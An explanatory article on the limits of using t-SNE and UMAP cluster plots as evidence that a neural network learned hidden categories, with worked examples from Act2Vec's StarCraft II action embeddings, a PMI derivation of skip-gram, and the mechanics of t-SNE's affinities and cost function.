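# Using t-SNE clusters as evidence that a model has learned hidden categories

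## The argument from clusters to learned categories

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) is a method for drawing data with hundreds or thousands of dimensions as a scatterplot on a plane. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced it in 2008. Together with UMAP, a related method from 2018, it has become a standard way to look inside a neural network. Researchers take the lists of numbers that a network computes, draw one point for each list, and colour the points by some property that the network never received as a label. If the colours fall into separate patches, they often conclude that the network learned the property on its own. Sometimes they are right, but the picture alone rarely settles the matter, because the conclusion bundles several claims together and the plot bears directly on only the weakest of them.

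### Vectors, hidden states and points

A neural network computes with numbers, so it has to represent whatever it handles, such as a word, a camera image or a move in a game, as a list of numbers called a vector. A vector of three numbers gives the position of a point in ordinary space, and a vector of 256 numbers does the same in a space of 256 dimensions. Nobody can picture that space, but we can calculate the distance between two points in it the same way as in three dimensions, by squaring the differences between corresponding numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. We can therefore tell which vectors are close together.

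An embedding is a vector that a model learns for an item. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2019), in *The Natural Language of Actions*, learned one for each type of action in several tasks. Their method, Act2Vec, adapts a technique for word embeddings: actions that people perform in the company of the same other actions end up with similar vectors. From 70,000 human drawings of squares they obtained vectors for 12 kinds of pen stroke. An action embedding of this sort stays the same after training, whoever draws the stroke and whenever. (Specialists in visualisation also call the two-dimensional picture an embedding. "Map" is the safer word for it.)

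A hidden state, by contrast, changes from moment to moment. Each layer of a network turns the numbers from the layer before into new numbers, called internal activations. The hidden state is the vector of these activations at one layer and one moment. It depends on the current input and, in a network with memory, on earlier inputs.

A point on a t-SNE map can stand for different things. On a map of action embeddings, each point is a type of action, so the map of pen strokes has only 12 points. A point can also be one occurrence of an action, for example when a model infers a vector from two successive video frames to explain the change between them. An hour of video then yields many thousands of points. Or a point can be one time step of an episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish. Successive time steps tend to resemble each other, so a tight clump of 200 points may come from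 a single episode and count as closer to one observation than to 200.

The oldest common way to reduce such vectors to two dimensions is principal component analysis, or PCA. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and plots each vector by its position along the two. No other linear projection onto a plane keeps more of the variance, though the amount kept can be small. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) includes examples in which the first two components held 48.9% of the variance in measurements of brain-organoid cells and 5.8% in human genotypes. Points that overlap on a PCA map can lie far apart along directions the map leaves out. t-SNE and UMAP instead use nonlinear mappings that try to keep neighbours together.

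A researcher can test for a category with a linear probe, which needs no picture. The researcher freezes the trained network, collects hidden states with their labels, and fits a weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant. The probe predicts one label if the weighted sum plus the constant is above zero and the other if it is below. Its score on vectors held back from the fitting shows how well a flat boundary separates the labels. The score can be high even without a gap between the labels. For example, the vectors could fill one even cloud, with one label on the left and the other on the right.

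### Clusters, categories and the usual argument

A cluster is a group of vectors that lie closer to one another than to the rest, whatever they have in common. A category is a distinction that people draw, such as attack against defence. The two need not coincide. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, point out that a single class can break into several clusters and that several classes can share one. Labels may also come from an outside source and have no relation to the features in the data. Even classes that a boundary separates cleanly may have no gap between them, so a probe can tell them apart although they don't form separate clusters.

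The usual argument does not account for this difference. A researcher trains a model without the label, projects its vectors onto a plane, colours the points by the label, sees separate colours, and concludes that the model discovered the category. Draganov and Dohn (2023), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, list 45 articles that map a network's learned vectors with t-SNE or UMAP to check that it extracts the right features. The reasoning is that if a network represents two kinds of input differently, their vectors should lie in different places, and the map should show this. Practitioners reason the same way. Everyone interviewed for *Emblaze* (2022), a study of tools for comparing embeddings, had used such maps to judge the overall structure of an embedding space.

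Act2Vec is a useful example because its conclusions go further than those in a typical figure caption. Tennenholtz and Mannor recorded 3,000 actions of a person steering through a maze of random walls, learned vectors for sequences of two and three moves, and plotted them with PCA. They saw "several logical clusters", divided by forward momentum and direction, and took this as a sign that the vectors capture people's understanding of movement. They drew similar conclusions from a t-SNE map of actions in the video game StarCraft II. They also ran tests that did not depend on visual judgment. In a drawing task, an agent that represented its past strokes with Act2Vec vectors learned better than one with random vectors. This is evidence that the vectors hold useful information, but it does not show whether the visible groups contributed to the gain, since the agent received sums of vectors and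 no clusters.

Draganov and Dohn informally tested how well people can judge a network by looking at such maps. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and mapped one of its layers at four points in training. The network classified more than 90% of the digits correctly at three of those points and 72% at the fourth. Colleagues who looked at the maps picked out the one from the weakest network about half the time. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so the maps carried some information about the quality of the network. But a method that misses a gap of nearly 20 points half the time is a poor way to answer subtler questions.

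There is also a circularity here, because designers of mapping methods use the same kind of coloured picture to judge the map rather than the network. They take labelled data, treat the labels as the truth, and praise a method whose map separates the colours. The abstract of *Sanity check for class-coloring-based evaluation of dimension reduction techniques* describes this as calling the reader "as a witness". Researchers who use the picture to judge a network assume instead that the map is accurate. A single picture cannot support both inferences, because separate colours may reflect either well-separated vectors or a method that widened a very small gap. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues warn that non-experts tend to assume the vectors are well separated.

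### Five claims in one conclusion

"The model discovered the category" contains at least five claims:

1. The map shows stable groups.
2. The original vectors form groups.
3. The groups match the category.
4. Training produced the match.
5. The network uses the distinction.

A hypothetical example shows how each step of the argument can hold while the next fails. Suppose a delivery robot uses a network with memory that learned to predict the next image from the robot's camera. The network received no labels for when the robot was carrying a parcel. A researcher records the hidden state at 2,000 time steps, plots the states with t-SNE, colours each point by whether the robot was carrying a parcel, and sees two separate clusters.

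Even if the same clusters appear on every rerun, the original vectors may form one continuous band, from empty corridors to crowded ones, which t-SNE splits at the same sparse spot each time. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that on some datasets the projections are extremely stable while they overfit noise, so stability is weaker evidence than it looks. t-SNE can even show groups where the data have none. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) drew 500 random points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE produced what look like dramatic clusters when perplexity (roughly, the number of neighbours considered for each point) was set very low.

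Something similar may happen with real networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes clustering the activations of DeepRx, a neural network that acts as a radio receiver. Clustering after UMAP produced 1,176 compact groups with no clear physical meaning. Clustering without UMAP assigned fewer samples to groups, but the 139 groups were easier to interpret, with some at the low and high ends of signal quality. UMAP may have split continuous regions into separate groups, but the paper presents this only as a suspicion, and the comparison does not prove it.

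Now suppose the robot's original vectors form two real groups, 1,000 from the day and 1,000 from the night. The robot delivers mostly by day, so 800 of the daytime points have the parcel colour and only 200 of the night-time points do. The islands on the map show real groups, day and night, but these don't match the parcel category. They only look like "parcel" and "no parcel" because of the delivery timetable.

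Suppose instead that the clusters match the hidden category without exception. The parcel sits on a tray in front of the camera and fills the lower third of every image. A copy of the network with random weights might well show the same two groups, because the images themselves already differ so much. In that case the match is real, but training did not produce it.

In a final case, the tray is out of the camera's view and only the trained network separates the two conditions, because the stop at the loading bay leaves a trace in its memory. Training produced this match between clusters and conditions. To test whether the network uses the trace, the researcher can overwrite a hidden state from a "parcel" moment so that it falls in the "no parcel" group, then let the network continue. If the predicted images stay the same, the later computation probably ignores the trace.

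A network can, however, use a category that does not appear as clusters on a t-SNE map. The distinction may run through its vectors as a smooth gradient, with no clusters, or the vectors may form clusters that the map misses. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes 2021 work by Yang and colleagues, who collected well-clustered real datasets that t-SNE failed to show faithfully even after reasonable tuning. A map without separate colours is therefore weak evidence that the network did not learn the category.

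### Exploring and confirming

The maps are still useful for exploration. The statistician John Tukey distinguished exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns nobody had thought of, from confirmatory analysis, which tests a stated hypothesis. For exploration, he called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". De Bodt and colleagues class two-dimensional maps as exploratory and give examples from their own work, including clusters of retracted papers that turned up on a map of scientific abstracts. If a pattern found at this stage turns out to be a false alarm, the researcher has lost an afternoon checking it.

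A t-SNE cluster is not enough to confirm that a model has learned a category, partly because researchers choose which map to print. An analyst who tries five perplexities, four layers of the network and six ways of colouring the points has 120 maps to choose from and will naturally print the clearest, which may look good by chance alone. Using the same vectors that suggested a category as proof of it also gives the hypothesis no chance to fail. People are also prone to see clusters in random scatter, a bias called the clustering illusion. De Bodt and colleagues advise against basing any definitive scientific statement on a two- or three-dimensional map, and recommend an independent test every time.

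Researchers often mix the two uses. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The papers commonly used a projection first to validate the dataset and the method, and then to generate new hypotheses. Misinterpretations were also common. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study them. They concluded that misuse persists despite years of published guidance. Several of the users regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism".

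### What to ask of a figure

A reader who meets a coloured map in a paper can get a long way with a handful of questions.

- What is one point, and how many separate episodes, players or action types lie behind all of them?
- Could the category have reached the network by another door, through its inputs or through regularities in the training data?
- Which method and settings produced the map, and how many other maps did the researchers look at? De Bodt and colleagues ask for software versions, parameters and an open account of the exploration.
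- Do the groups show up in the original vectors, by a measure that never touches the map? Several of the practitioners in *Emblaze* already had a simple check of this kind: pick a point and look at its nearest neighbours in the original space.
- What else would colour the islands just as neatly? Time of day did so for the robot. In a game it might be the player, the level or the minute of play.
- What does the same map look like for an untrained network, or for the raw inputs?
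- If the paper states that the network *uses* the category, did anyone alter the distinction inside the network and measure what changed?

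## What the training data already imply: StarCraft II actions

Before drawing a map, it helps to list the groups that the training data and objective would produce anyway. Some groups follow from the rules of a game or the layout of a dataset. Finding these on the map shows only that training worked, not that the model discovered anything. Act2Vec, which gives each type of action a vector based on the actions around it, is a useful example because its objective is simple enough to work through by hand. Its map of StarCraft II actions has some predictable groups and at least one that is harder to explain by the data and objective alone.

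### How Act2Vec learns from neighbouring actions

Almost all of Act2Vec's method comes from research on language. Linguists had argued since the 1950s that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues used this idea to develop a fast training method, the skip-gram model with negative sampling, which became widely known through the software package word2vec. Tennenholtz and Mannor ran the same method on records of actions.

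The context of an action consists of the few actions just before and after it (two on each side in the drawing experiment). Every action has a vector *a*, and it has a second vector *c* for the times when it serves as the context of another action. Training then poses a guessing task: given an action and a context, did the pair occur in the record, or did the program make it up? The answer depends on the dot product *a · c*, which we get by multiplying the corresponding numbers of the two vectors and adding the products. The logistic function σ turns the dot product into a probability:

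P(real pair) = σ(*a · c*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a · c*))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of one half, a large positive one gives nearly 1, and a large negative one gives nearly 0. For every real pair the program also makes up *k* false ones, by drawing contexts *c′* at random in proportion to how often they occur. It then adjusts the vectors to raise

log σ(*a · c*) + *k* · E[log σ(−*a · c′*)]

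where E stands for the average over the random draws. The first term grows when real pairs have high dot products, and the second grows when random pairs have low ones. The formula contains no term for race, type of action or strategy.

### The table behind the vectors

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which vectors this objective favours. Take one action and one context, and write *x* for their dot product. Suppose the pair occurs n(a,c) times among N pairs in total, the action n(a) times and the context n(c) times. Chance alone would produce the pair n(a)·n(c)/N times, and the program makes up *k* times that many. Everything in the objective that depends on this pair is then

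n(a,c) · log σ(*x*) + *k* · [n(a)·n(c)/N] · log σ(−*x*)

The best *x* is the one where the slope is zero, which happens when n(a,c)·σ(−*x*) equals *k*·[n(a)·n(c)/N]·σ(*x*). Since σ(*x*)/σ(−*x*) = e^*x*, this gives

*x* = ln [ n(a,c)·N / (n(a)·n(c)) ] − ln *k*

The first logarithm is the pair's pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If a pair would occur 5 times by chance but occurs 20 times in the record, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A PMI of 0 means the pair occurs exactly as often as it would by chance.

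So skip-gram training approximates a table of PMI values minus a constant, with a row for each action and a column for each context. It factorises this table into two smaller ones, the action vectors and the context vectors, whose product is close to the original. If two actions have identical rows, their vectors need the same dot product with every context vector, which forces the two action vectors to be identical if the context vectors span the space. If the rows are only similar, we should expect similar vectors, though Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that the method maximises the dot product between similar words.

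The approximation can be rough. The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough for each dot product to take its best value independently of the others. In Levy and Goldberg's runs on English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533 words and *k* = 5, vectors of 100 numbers deviated by 39.3% from the best possible value of the objective, and vectors of 1,000 numbers by 7.1%. When the vectors are too short, frequent pairs take priority in the objective, so predictions from the table are least reliable for rare actions. Still, for common actions, the table gives a forecast of the map that requires only counting.

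### The StarCraft II map

In StarCraft II each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which determines the buildings they can construct, the units they can train and the abilities they can research. Tennenholtz and Mannor collected over a million replays by professionals and amateurs, containing more than two billion actions, the equivalent of about 100 years of continuous play. The game's interface for AI research represents these actions with over 500 functions, such as training a particular unit, and each function can take arguments such as a position on the screen. They ignored the arguments, so "train a Marine" counts as the same action wherever and whenever it happens.

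Their t-SNE map of all the action functions shows three separate groups, one for each race. The actions shared by all races lie in the middle, at what they describe as an equal distance from the groups. A second map, of Terran actions alone, has regions for constructing buildings, training units, research and effects. Within these regions, the researchers found smaller groups that they linked to common strategies. They concluded that the actions "seem arbitrary in their raw form" and that Act2Vec captures their relations.

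A Terran player can't produce a Zerg unit, so actions that belong to different races almost never occur in the same player's record, and the PMI table already separates them. The absence of race labels in training therefore doesn't show that the model discovered the races, as the usual argument would conclude.

### A toy game with two sides

A game small enough to calculate by hand shows how much of the map follows from this rule alone. Suppose side A has the actions A1 and A2, side B has B1 and B2, and both sides can use a shared action S. A pair is an action and the one right after it. Players have no preferences among their side's three actions, so within each side, each of the nine ordered pairs, repeats included, occurs 10 times. A1 and A2 never occur next to B1 or B2.

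That makes 90 pairs for each side and 180 in all. A1 comes first in 30 of them, and so do A2, B1 and B2, while S comes first in 60 because both sides play it. The same numbers hold for second place. Chance would produce the pair A1, A2 in 30 × 30 / 180 = 5 cases, and it occurs 10 times, so its PMI is ln 2 = 0.69. For A1 followed by S, chance predicts 30 × 60 / 180 = 10 cases, exactly what we have, and the PMI is 0. A pair such as A1, B1 never occurs, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common remedy in language research is to replace all negative values with 0, which gives this table:

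| | A1 | A2 | S | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If we treat each row as a vector, A1 and A2 coincide, and so do B1 and B2. An A row and a B row differ by 0.69 in four places, so they are √(4 × 0.69²) = 1.39 apart. The shared action's row differs from each of them by 0.69 in two places, so it is 0.98 from both. This gives one group for each side with the shared action between them, as on the StarCraft II map, even though this game has no strategy and its players don't prefer any move to any other.

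Setting the negative values to 0 understates the gap, since it treats a pair that never occurs like one that occurs as often as chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg mention another remedy, which is to add a small invented count to every cell. If we add 1 to each of the 25 cells, the distance between A and B grows to 4.80, and the shared action lies 2.66 from each, much closer to the midpoint. Skip-gram does neither, and keeps pushing the dot products of unseen pairs down for as long as training and the length of the vectors allow.

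### Absent labels and implied labels

Saying that a model was given no label means only that the training file had no label column. The rest of the data can still imply the label, and for StarCraft II it clearly does. A short program could recover the races without any learning by noting which actions ever appear in the same player's record and ignoring those that appear alongside all the others.

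The same confusion occurs in current work. *EventGPT* (Lee, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on five seasons of Premier League football to predict the next event in a match, given the players' identities. The model learned a vector for each player, and a t-SNE map of these vectors groups players by position, with wing-backs between defenders and wingers. Lee and colleagues stress that this structure arose "without using any positional labels during training". But the training data include the pitch coordinates of every event, and the model has to predict the coordinates of the next event. Centre-backs and wingers spend the match in different places, so a vector that helps to predict location will separate them. A plot of each player's average coordinates might show much the same groups. It would be more surprising if the map separated two wingers who cover the same part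 of the pitch but play differently.

Deleting the obvious clues from the data does not necessarily remove the pattern. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why the vectors for the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. They proved that a circle follows if the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, as it roughly does on Wikipedia. Then they removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from the table of word co-occurrences. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order (the researchers left out "May", which has other uses). Many other words are also seasonal. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", while "beach" occurs more often near "August". A small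 set of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

Their explanation also applies to games. Each seasonal word adds to the same broad pattern in the table, while the deleted cells stay at 12 × 12. Something similar holds for distinctions with two values. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) models words as sets of yes-or-no attributes to explain why analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" survive when all the word pairs involved are removed from the corpus. A researcher who deletes one race-specific action from the StarCraft II replays would therefore still find the races, since hundreds of other actions also indicate them.

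The layout of the input can also imply a category. *Play Style Identification Using Low-Level Representations of Play Traces in MicroRTS* (2025) compares several ways of encoding matches in a small strategy game before clustering them by style. Encoders that received one player's actions, with or without the game states, did slightly better on the clustering measures than an encoder that received states alone. The suggested reason is that the states cover both players and distinguish them by only one feature, the owner of each unit, while the action records cover only one player.

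A model that learns without labels can only find categories that its data imply in some sense, so being implied by the data cannot by itself disqualify a category as a discovery. It matters how easily the category can be derived from the data. For the StarCraft II races, a list of which players can take which actions is enough, and the model need not represent anything like a race to use that information. We can say only that it separates actions that never occur together. The word "discovered" becomes more justified when the category is harder to derive and simple counts under the rules of the game would not give the same groups.

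### Groups that are harder to predict

The regions on the Terran map are an intermediate case. All Terran actions are open to all Terran players, so the argument about races doesn't apply. But construction and training might still separate for mundane reasons. Players order a building through a worker and train a soldier through a building, so the clicks around the two kinds of action may differ. Construction is also concentrated early in a match. Such habits can affect the counts without any concept of what a building is.

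Tennenholtz and Mannor describe three strategic groups, some of which are stronger evidence than others. One puts the Ghost, a special unit, next to the Nuke. This pair is expected from the game's rules, because only a Ghost can call in a nuclear strike. Another group contains three infantry upgrades (Stimpack, Combat Shield and Concussive Shells), which, as the researchers note, players research at the same structure. Players who select that structure for one upgrade can easily order the next.

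The remaining group contains the actions that train Marines, Marauders, Medivacs and Widow Mines. Marines are all-purpose infantry, Marauders absorb damage for them, and Medivacs transport and heal both. Widow Mines are light mechanical mines that players combine with Marines and Medivacs in a standard opening. These units come from three production buildings, so a shared building can't explain the group. Players have to choose which units to combine, and good combinations help them win matches.

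But the researchers found this group by studying the finished map and then explained it. Fifteen kinds of unit can form 1,365 groups of four, and an expert could tell a plausible story about many of them. The stage of the match could also explain the group. Suppose two actions become available only in the second half of every game, and players then choose them independently. If each makes up 10% of the actions in that half, each makes up 5% overall, and chance would make them neighbours in 0.25% of all pairs. They are actually neighbours in 1% of the second-half pairs, or 0.5% of all pairs. The ratio is 2 and the PMI is 0.69, the same value as between two actions of one side in the toy game, even though the only link between these two actions is that both unlock late.

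A fair test would compute the PMI of Marauders and Medivacs only among moments at the same minute of the match and with the same buildings standing. If the association remains, players are choosing these units together; otherwise, the group reflects the order in which the game unlocks things. Tennenholtz and Mannor define a PMI that holds a third factor fixed in this way, but they don't use it to check the strategic groups.

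The test also needs a list of strategies from people who have not seen the t-SNE map. Build orders, which are timed lists of what a player constructs and trains, are a good source because players have long used them to classify styles of play. *TacticCraft* (2025), which adapts a StarCraft II agent's tactics to instructions in ordinary language, extracted build orders from about 50,000 Zerg-against-Zerg replays of strong players. Using a single race also ensures that differences in race cannot produce any of the groups. A similar set of Terran-against-Terran replays would let a researcher name the combinations in advance, train Act2Vec on half the replays and check the other half.

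Varying the number of dimensions in the action vectors provides another check. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives how word vectors capture finer patterns in the co-occurrence table as dimensions are added. If action vectors behave the same way, the races should separate with very few dimensions, and a real strategic group should appear only with more dimensions and then remain as others are added. A group that appears and disappears as the number of dimensions changes is probably noise.

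Passing these tests does not establish what a group means. Two actions can have similar contexts because players use them together, like Marines and Medivacs, or because players use one in place of the other, and skip-gram can put both kinds of pair close together. Claiming that a group is a combined strategy therefore requires checking the raw sequences to see whether its members occur in the same matches.

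### What the drawing and navigation tests add

The Act2Vec paper's tests that don't rely on a t-SNE map use two other tasks. In the first, drawing a square, each of the 12 strokes was 20 pixels long. Four were straight and eight had a corner in the middle. The agent was rewarded only at the end, with up to 1 for sides of the required length and a small penalty if the shape didn't have four sides.

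The map for this task was also largely predictable. People who draw a square in one unbroken line go either clockwise or anticlockwise. Going clockwise, they use the corner "right, then down" but never "down, then right". The eight corner strokes therefore fall into two sets of four that rarely appear in the same drawing, while both directions share the straight strokes, much as in the toy game. Counting which strokes occur together would produce the symmetry between the two drawing directions that Tennenholtz and Mannor noticed on their map.

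The performance test is stronger evidence. The agent's only information about its drawing was the sum of the vectors of its past strokes, and the researchers compared several sets of vectors. One-hot vectors have 12 numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 that identifies the stroke. Random vectors have five numbers, like the Act2Vec vectors, but no learned arrangement. The researchers ran 100 trials with random vectors, generating new ones each time, and 15 with each of the other sets. Act2Vec did best for squares of both 40 and 60 pixels, and its advantage was larger on the longer task. Its results also varied less from trial to trial.

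The one-hot comparison is the more informative of the two because a sum of one-hot vectors gives an exact count of each stroke so far, and no sum of other fixed vectors can contain more information. Act2Vec's advantage must therefore come from how the information is represented, presumably because strokes with similar roles have similar vectors, which lets the agent apply what it learned about one stroke to another. A useful further control would keep the Act2Vec vectors but randomly reassign them to strokes. This would preserve the groups of vectors but change which strokes belong to them, so a drop in performance would show that the assignment matters.

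In the navigation task, the researchers gave the vectors from the maze recordings to an agent in a three-dimensional game, where it had to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. The moves were forward, turn left and turn right, and the agent estimated the value of each from the current image. Such an agent normally learns separate weights for each move. This one calculated the weights from the move's Act2Vec vector, so that similar moves started with similar estimates, and this improved its results. The agent earned 20% more reward when its actions were sequences of two moves than when they were single moves.

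Sequences of three brought no further gain at first. The researchers suspected the problem was the agent's exploration, which chose at random among all 27 sequences. They divided the vectors into clusters with k-means and had the agent first pick a cluster at random and then a sequence within it. With six clusters, for example, a sequence in a cluster of two would come up in 1 of 12 exploratory moves instead of 1 of 27. Rewards for sequences of three then rose, though the result depended on the random starting point of the clustering.

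This is the only experiment in the paper that uses the clusters themselves, and those clusters came from the original vectors rather than a t-SNE map. It lacks a control that randomly divides the 27 sequences into clusters of the same sizes. Without that control, we can't tell whether the gain came from meaningful groups or from trying some sequences more often than others.

The paper also has a theorem that an agent loses little by treating two actions as one if they have nearly the same PMI with the next state of the environment. The theorem doesn't cover the maps, because the experiments use neighbouring actions as context and ignore states. Its guarantee is also extremely loose. With the navigation task's discount factor of 0.99, it allows a loss of about 594 million times the difference in PMI, while no policy in the theorem's setting can be worth more than 100.

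Neither task provides evidence about Marines and Medivacs. Tennenholtz and Mannor trained no StarCraft II agent and reported only the maps, so the strategic groups still need a separate test.

### Later tests of action groups

Later researchers have tested action groups more directly, though not the ones in StarCraft II. In *Transfer with Action Embeddings for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) learned vectors for actions from their effects, using a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action's vector. On a grid where each action consists of three steps, the vectors for the 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 actions formed 16 groups.

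That number is easy to predict, because three steps can end on exactly 16 different squares. Nine of the 64 actions, for instance, end one square up. A network that only has to predict where the agent will be doesn't need to distinguish "up, up, down" from "left, up, right", except near a wall. The example also shows why we need to know the objective as well as the data. The records came from an agent that moved at random, so no action had a preferred neighbour and every PMI was close to 0. Act2Vec would therefore have found no groups in these data, although this network found 16.

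Chen and colleagues then used the vectors to transfer a trained agent to tasks with different actions. The agent outputs a point in the vector space and performs the nearest available action, so its choice depends directly on which actions are neighbours. It learned the new tasks faster than an agent that started from scratch. Simpler transfer, without action vectors, did well on the easiest tasks but made learning worse on harder ones. These results are good evidence that neighbouring actions are similar, though they don't require gaps between groups.

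In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) plotted tools that were absent from training on t-SNE maps, coloured by tool type. The types still formed groups, so the model had not merely memorised each tool. But tools of different types may already look different in the raw observations from which the model computes their vectors. Checking this requires a comparison with those observations.

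The closest thing to a test of strategic groups comes from chess and poker. In *Hunt Takes Hare* (2024), Rabii and Cook ran word2vec on chess records and found both basic rules and subtler strategic ideas in the vectors. In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), Kim and Sandholm used GloVe, another method that learns from co-occurrence counts, and first listed nearest neighbours in the original space. For the chess move "Qf7+", a queen giving check on the square f7, all seven nearest neighbours were queen checks near that square without a capture. GloVe treats each move as an indivisible symbol, so it could not have learned this from the notation. But positions that allow one of these checks probably often allow another, so the rules of chess may explain part of the result.

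Their poker example shows groups of substitutes. In a simplified game with 256 cards of different rank, each player receives only one card, so no hand contains two cards. Yet the nearest neighbours of card 127 were all between 119 and 126. Cards of similar strength lead to similar betting, so they appear in similar contexts.

Kim and Sandholm then tested the groups by using them to simplify games. They clustered the action vectors and merged the actions in each cluster, which shrinks a game enough for a computer to solve. They carried the solution back to the full game and measured its exploitability, which is how much the players could gain on average by departing from it. Bad groups merge actions that a good player has to keep apart, so exploitability measures the harm from grouping mistakes that would not be visible on a coloured map. The groups led to effective play, but they did not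 beat methods designed for a specific game.

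## How t-SNE draws the map and which settings to choose

On the StarCraft II map, the shared actions seem to lie equally far from all three race groups. To judge whether a detail like that reflects the data, we need to know what t-SNE keeps and discards. t-SNE first converts the distances between vectors into a table of how strongly each pair of points counts as neighbours. It then moves points on a plane until the neighbours there match the table as well as possible.

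### From distances to affinities

The formulas here come from van der Maaten and Hinton's original article, which the journal *Computo* reissued as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023). For each point i, imagine a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centred on its vector. The affinity of point i for another point j is the height of the curve at j, divided by the sum of the heights at all other points:

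p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two vectors, σᵢ is the width of the curve, and the sum runs over every point except i. Each point's affinities add up to 1.

Suppose a point has only three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 4, and the curve has a width of 1. The heights of the curve are e^−0.5 = 0.607, e^−2 = 0.135 and e^−8 = 0.0003, which gives affinities of 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005. The farthest point is only four times as far away as the nearest, but it has about 1/1,800 of its affinity. If we move it out to distance 8, its affinity falls to practically zero and the other two stay at 0.82 and 0.18. The affinities are nearly the same in both cases, so they hold very little information about far distances.

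The user does not set the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses a perplexity, and the program looks for the width that produces it at each point:

Perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) · log₂ p(j|i)

H is the entropy of the affinities in bits. If a point has ten neighbours with equal affinity and no others, its perplexity is 10, so perplexity measures the effective number of neighbours. In the example, H is 0.69 and the perplexity is about 1.6. With a width of 2, the affinities would be 0.54, 0.37 and 0.08, and the perplexity would be about 2.5. *Convergence analysis of t-SNE as a gradient flow for point cloud* (2024) shows that perplexity always rises with the width. The program can therefore approach the right width by trying a value and then raising or lowering it.

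t-SNE gives each point its own width, so the curves are narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones. Suppose another point has neighbours at distances 10, 20 and 40. For the same perplexity, the program sets the width to 10, and the affinities are again 0.82, 0.18 and 0.0005. The tenfold difference in scale is therefore lost before t-SNE draws the map.

The affinity of i for j usually differs from that of j for i, so t-SNE averages them, where n is the number of points:

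pᵢⱼ = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n

Averaging the two affinities matters most for outliers. The affinity from our point to the point at distance 4 is only 0.0005. But if that distant point has no closer neighbours, its own curve widens until it reaches the required perplexity, and its affinity to our point might be 0.4. The average is then about 0.2, before the division by n. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose this rule because otherwise an outlier's position on the map would hardly affect the fit. As a result, t-SNE ties even a very isolated vector to some group.

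### From affinities to a picture

On the plane, t-SNE measures affinity with a different curve. If Dᵢⱼ is the distance between two points on the map, then

qᵢⱼ = (1 + Dᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + Dₖₗ²)⁻¹

where the sum runs over all pairs of different points. This is the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which gives the method its "t". It falls off slowly. At a distance of 3 its height is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, while the Gaussian curve that an earlier version of the method used on the plane has a height of e^−9, about 0.0001.

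t-SNE uses a t-distribution on the map, which falls more slowly than a Gaussian, because a plane has far too little room for all the points that are at moderate distances in high-dimensional data. At most three points on a plane can be equally far from one another, while in ten dimensions 11 can. Doubling the radius of a circle gives four times the area, but doubling the radius of a ten-dimensional ball gives 1,024 times the volume. With a Gaussian curve, the points at moderate distances crowd together in the middle of the map. The t-distribution lets t-SNE put them farther out.

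The drawback of the t-distribution is that it widens gaps. Suppose the nearest neighbour from our example is at distance 1 on the plane. With a Gaussian curve, the other two would have the right affinities relative to it at distances of 2 and 4, the same proportions as in the data. With the t-distribution, they have to be at 2.8 and 60. On a real map, the pull of other points would keep the farthest one much closer than 60, but a moderate gap in the data can still become a wide one in the picture.

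To measure how well the map fits the table, t-SNE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ · ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE penalizes the two kinds of error very differently. If close neighbours with p = 0.01 end up far apart, with q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.046 to the total. If distant points with p = 0.0001 end up close together, with q = 0.01, the pair's own term is −0.0005. This second error is penalized only indirectly, because all the q values add up to 1 and a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others. The best map therefore keeps neighbours together even if some originally distant points land beside them.

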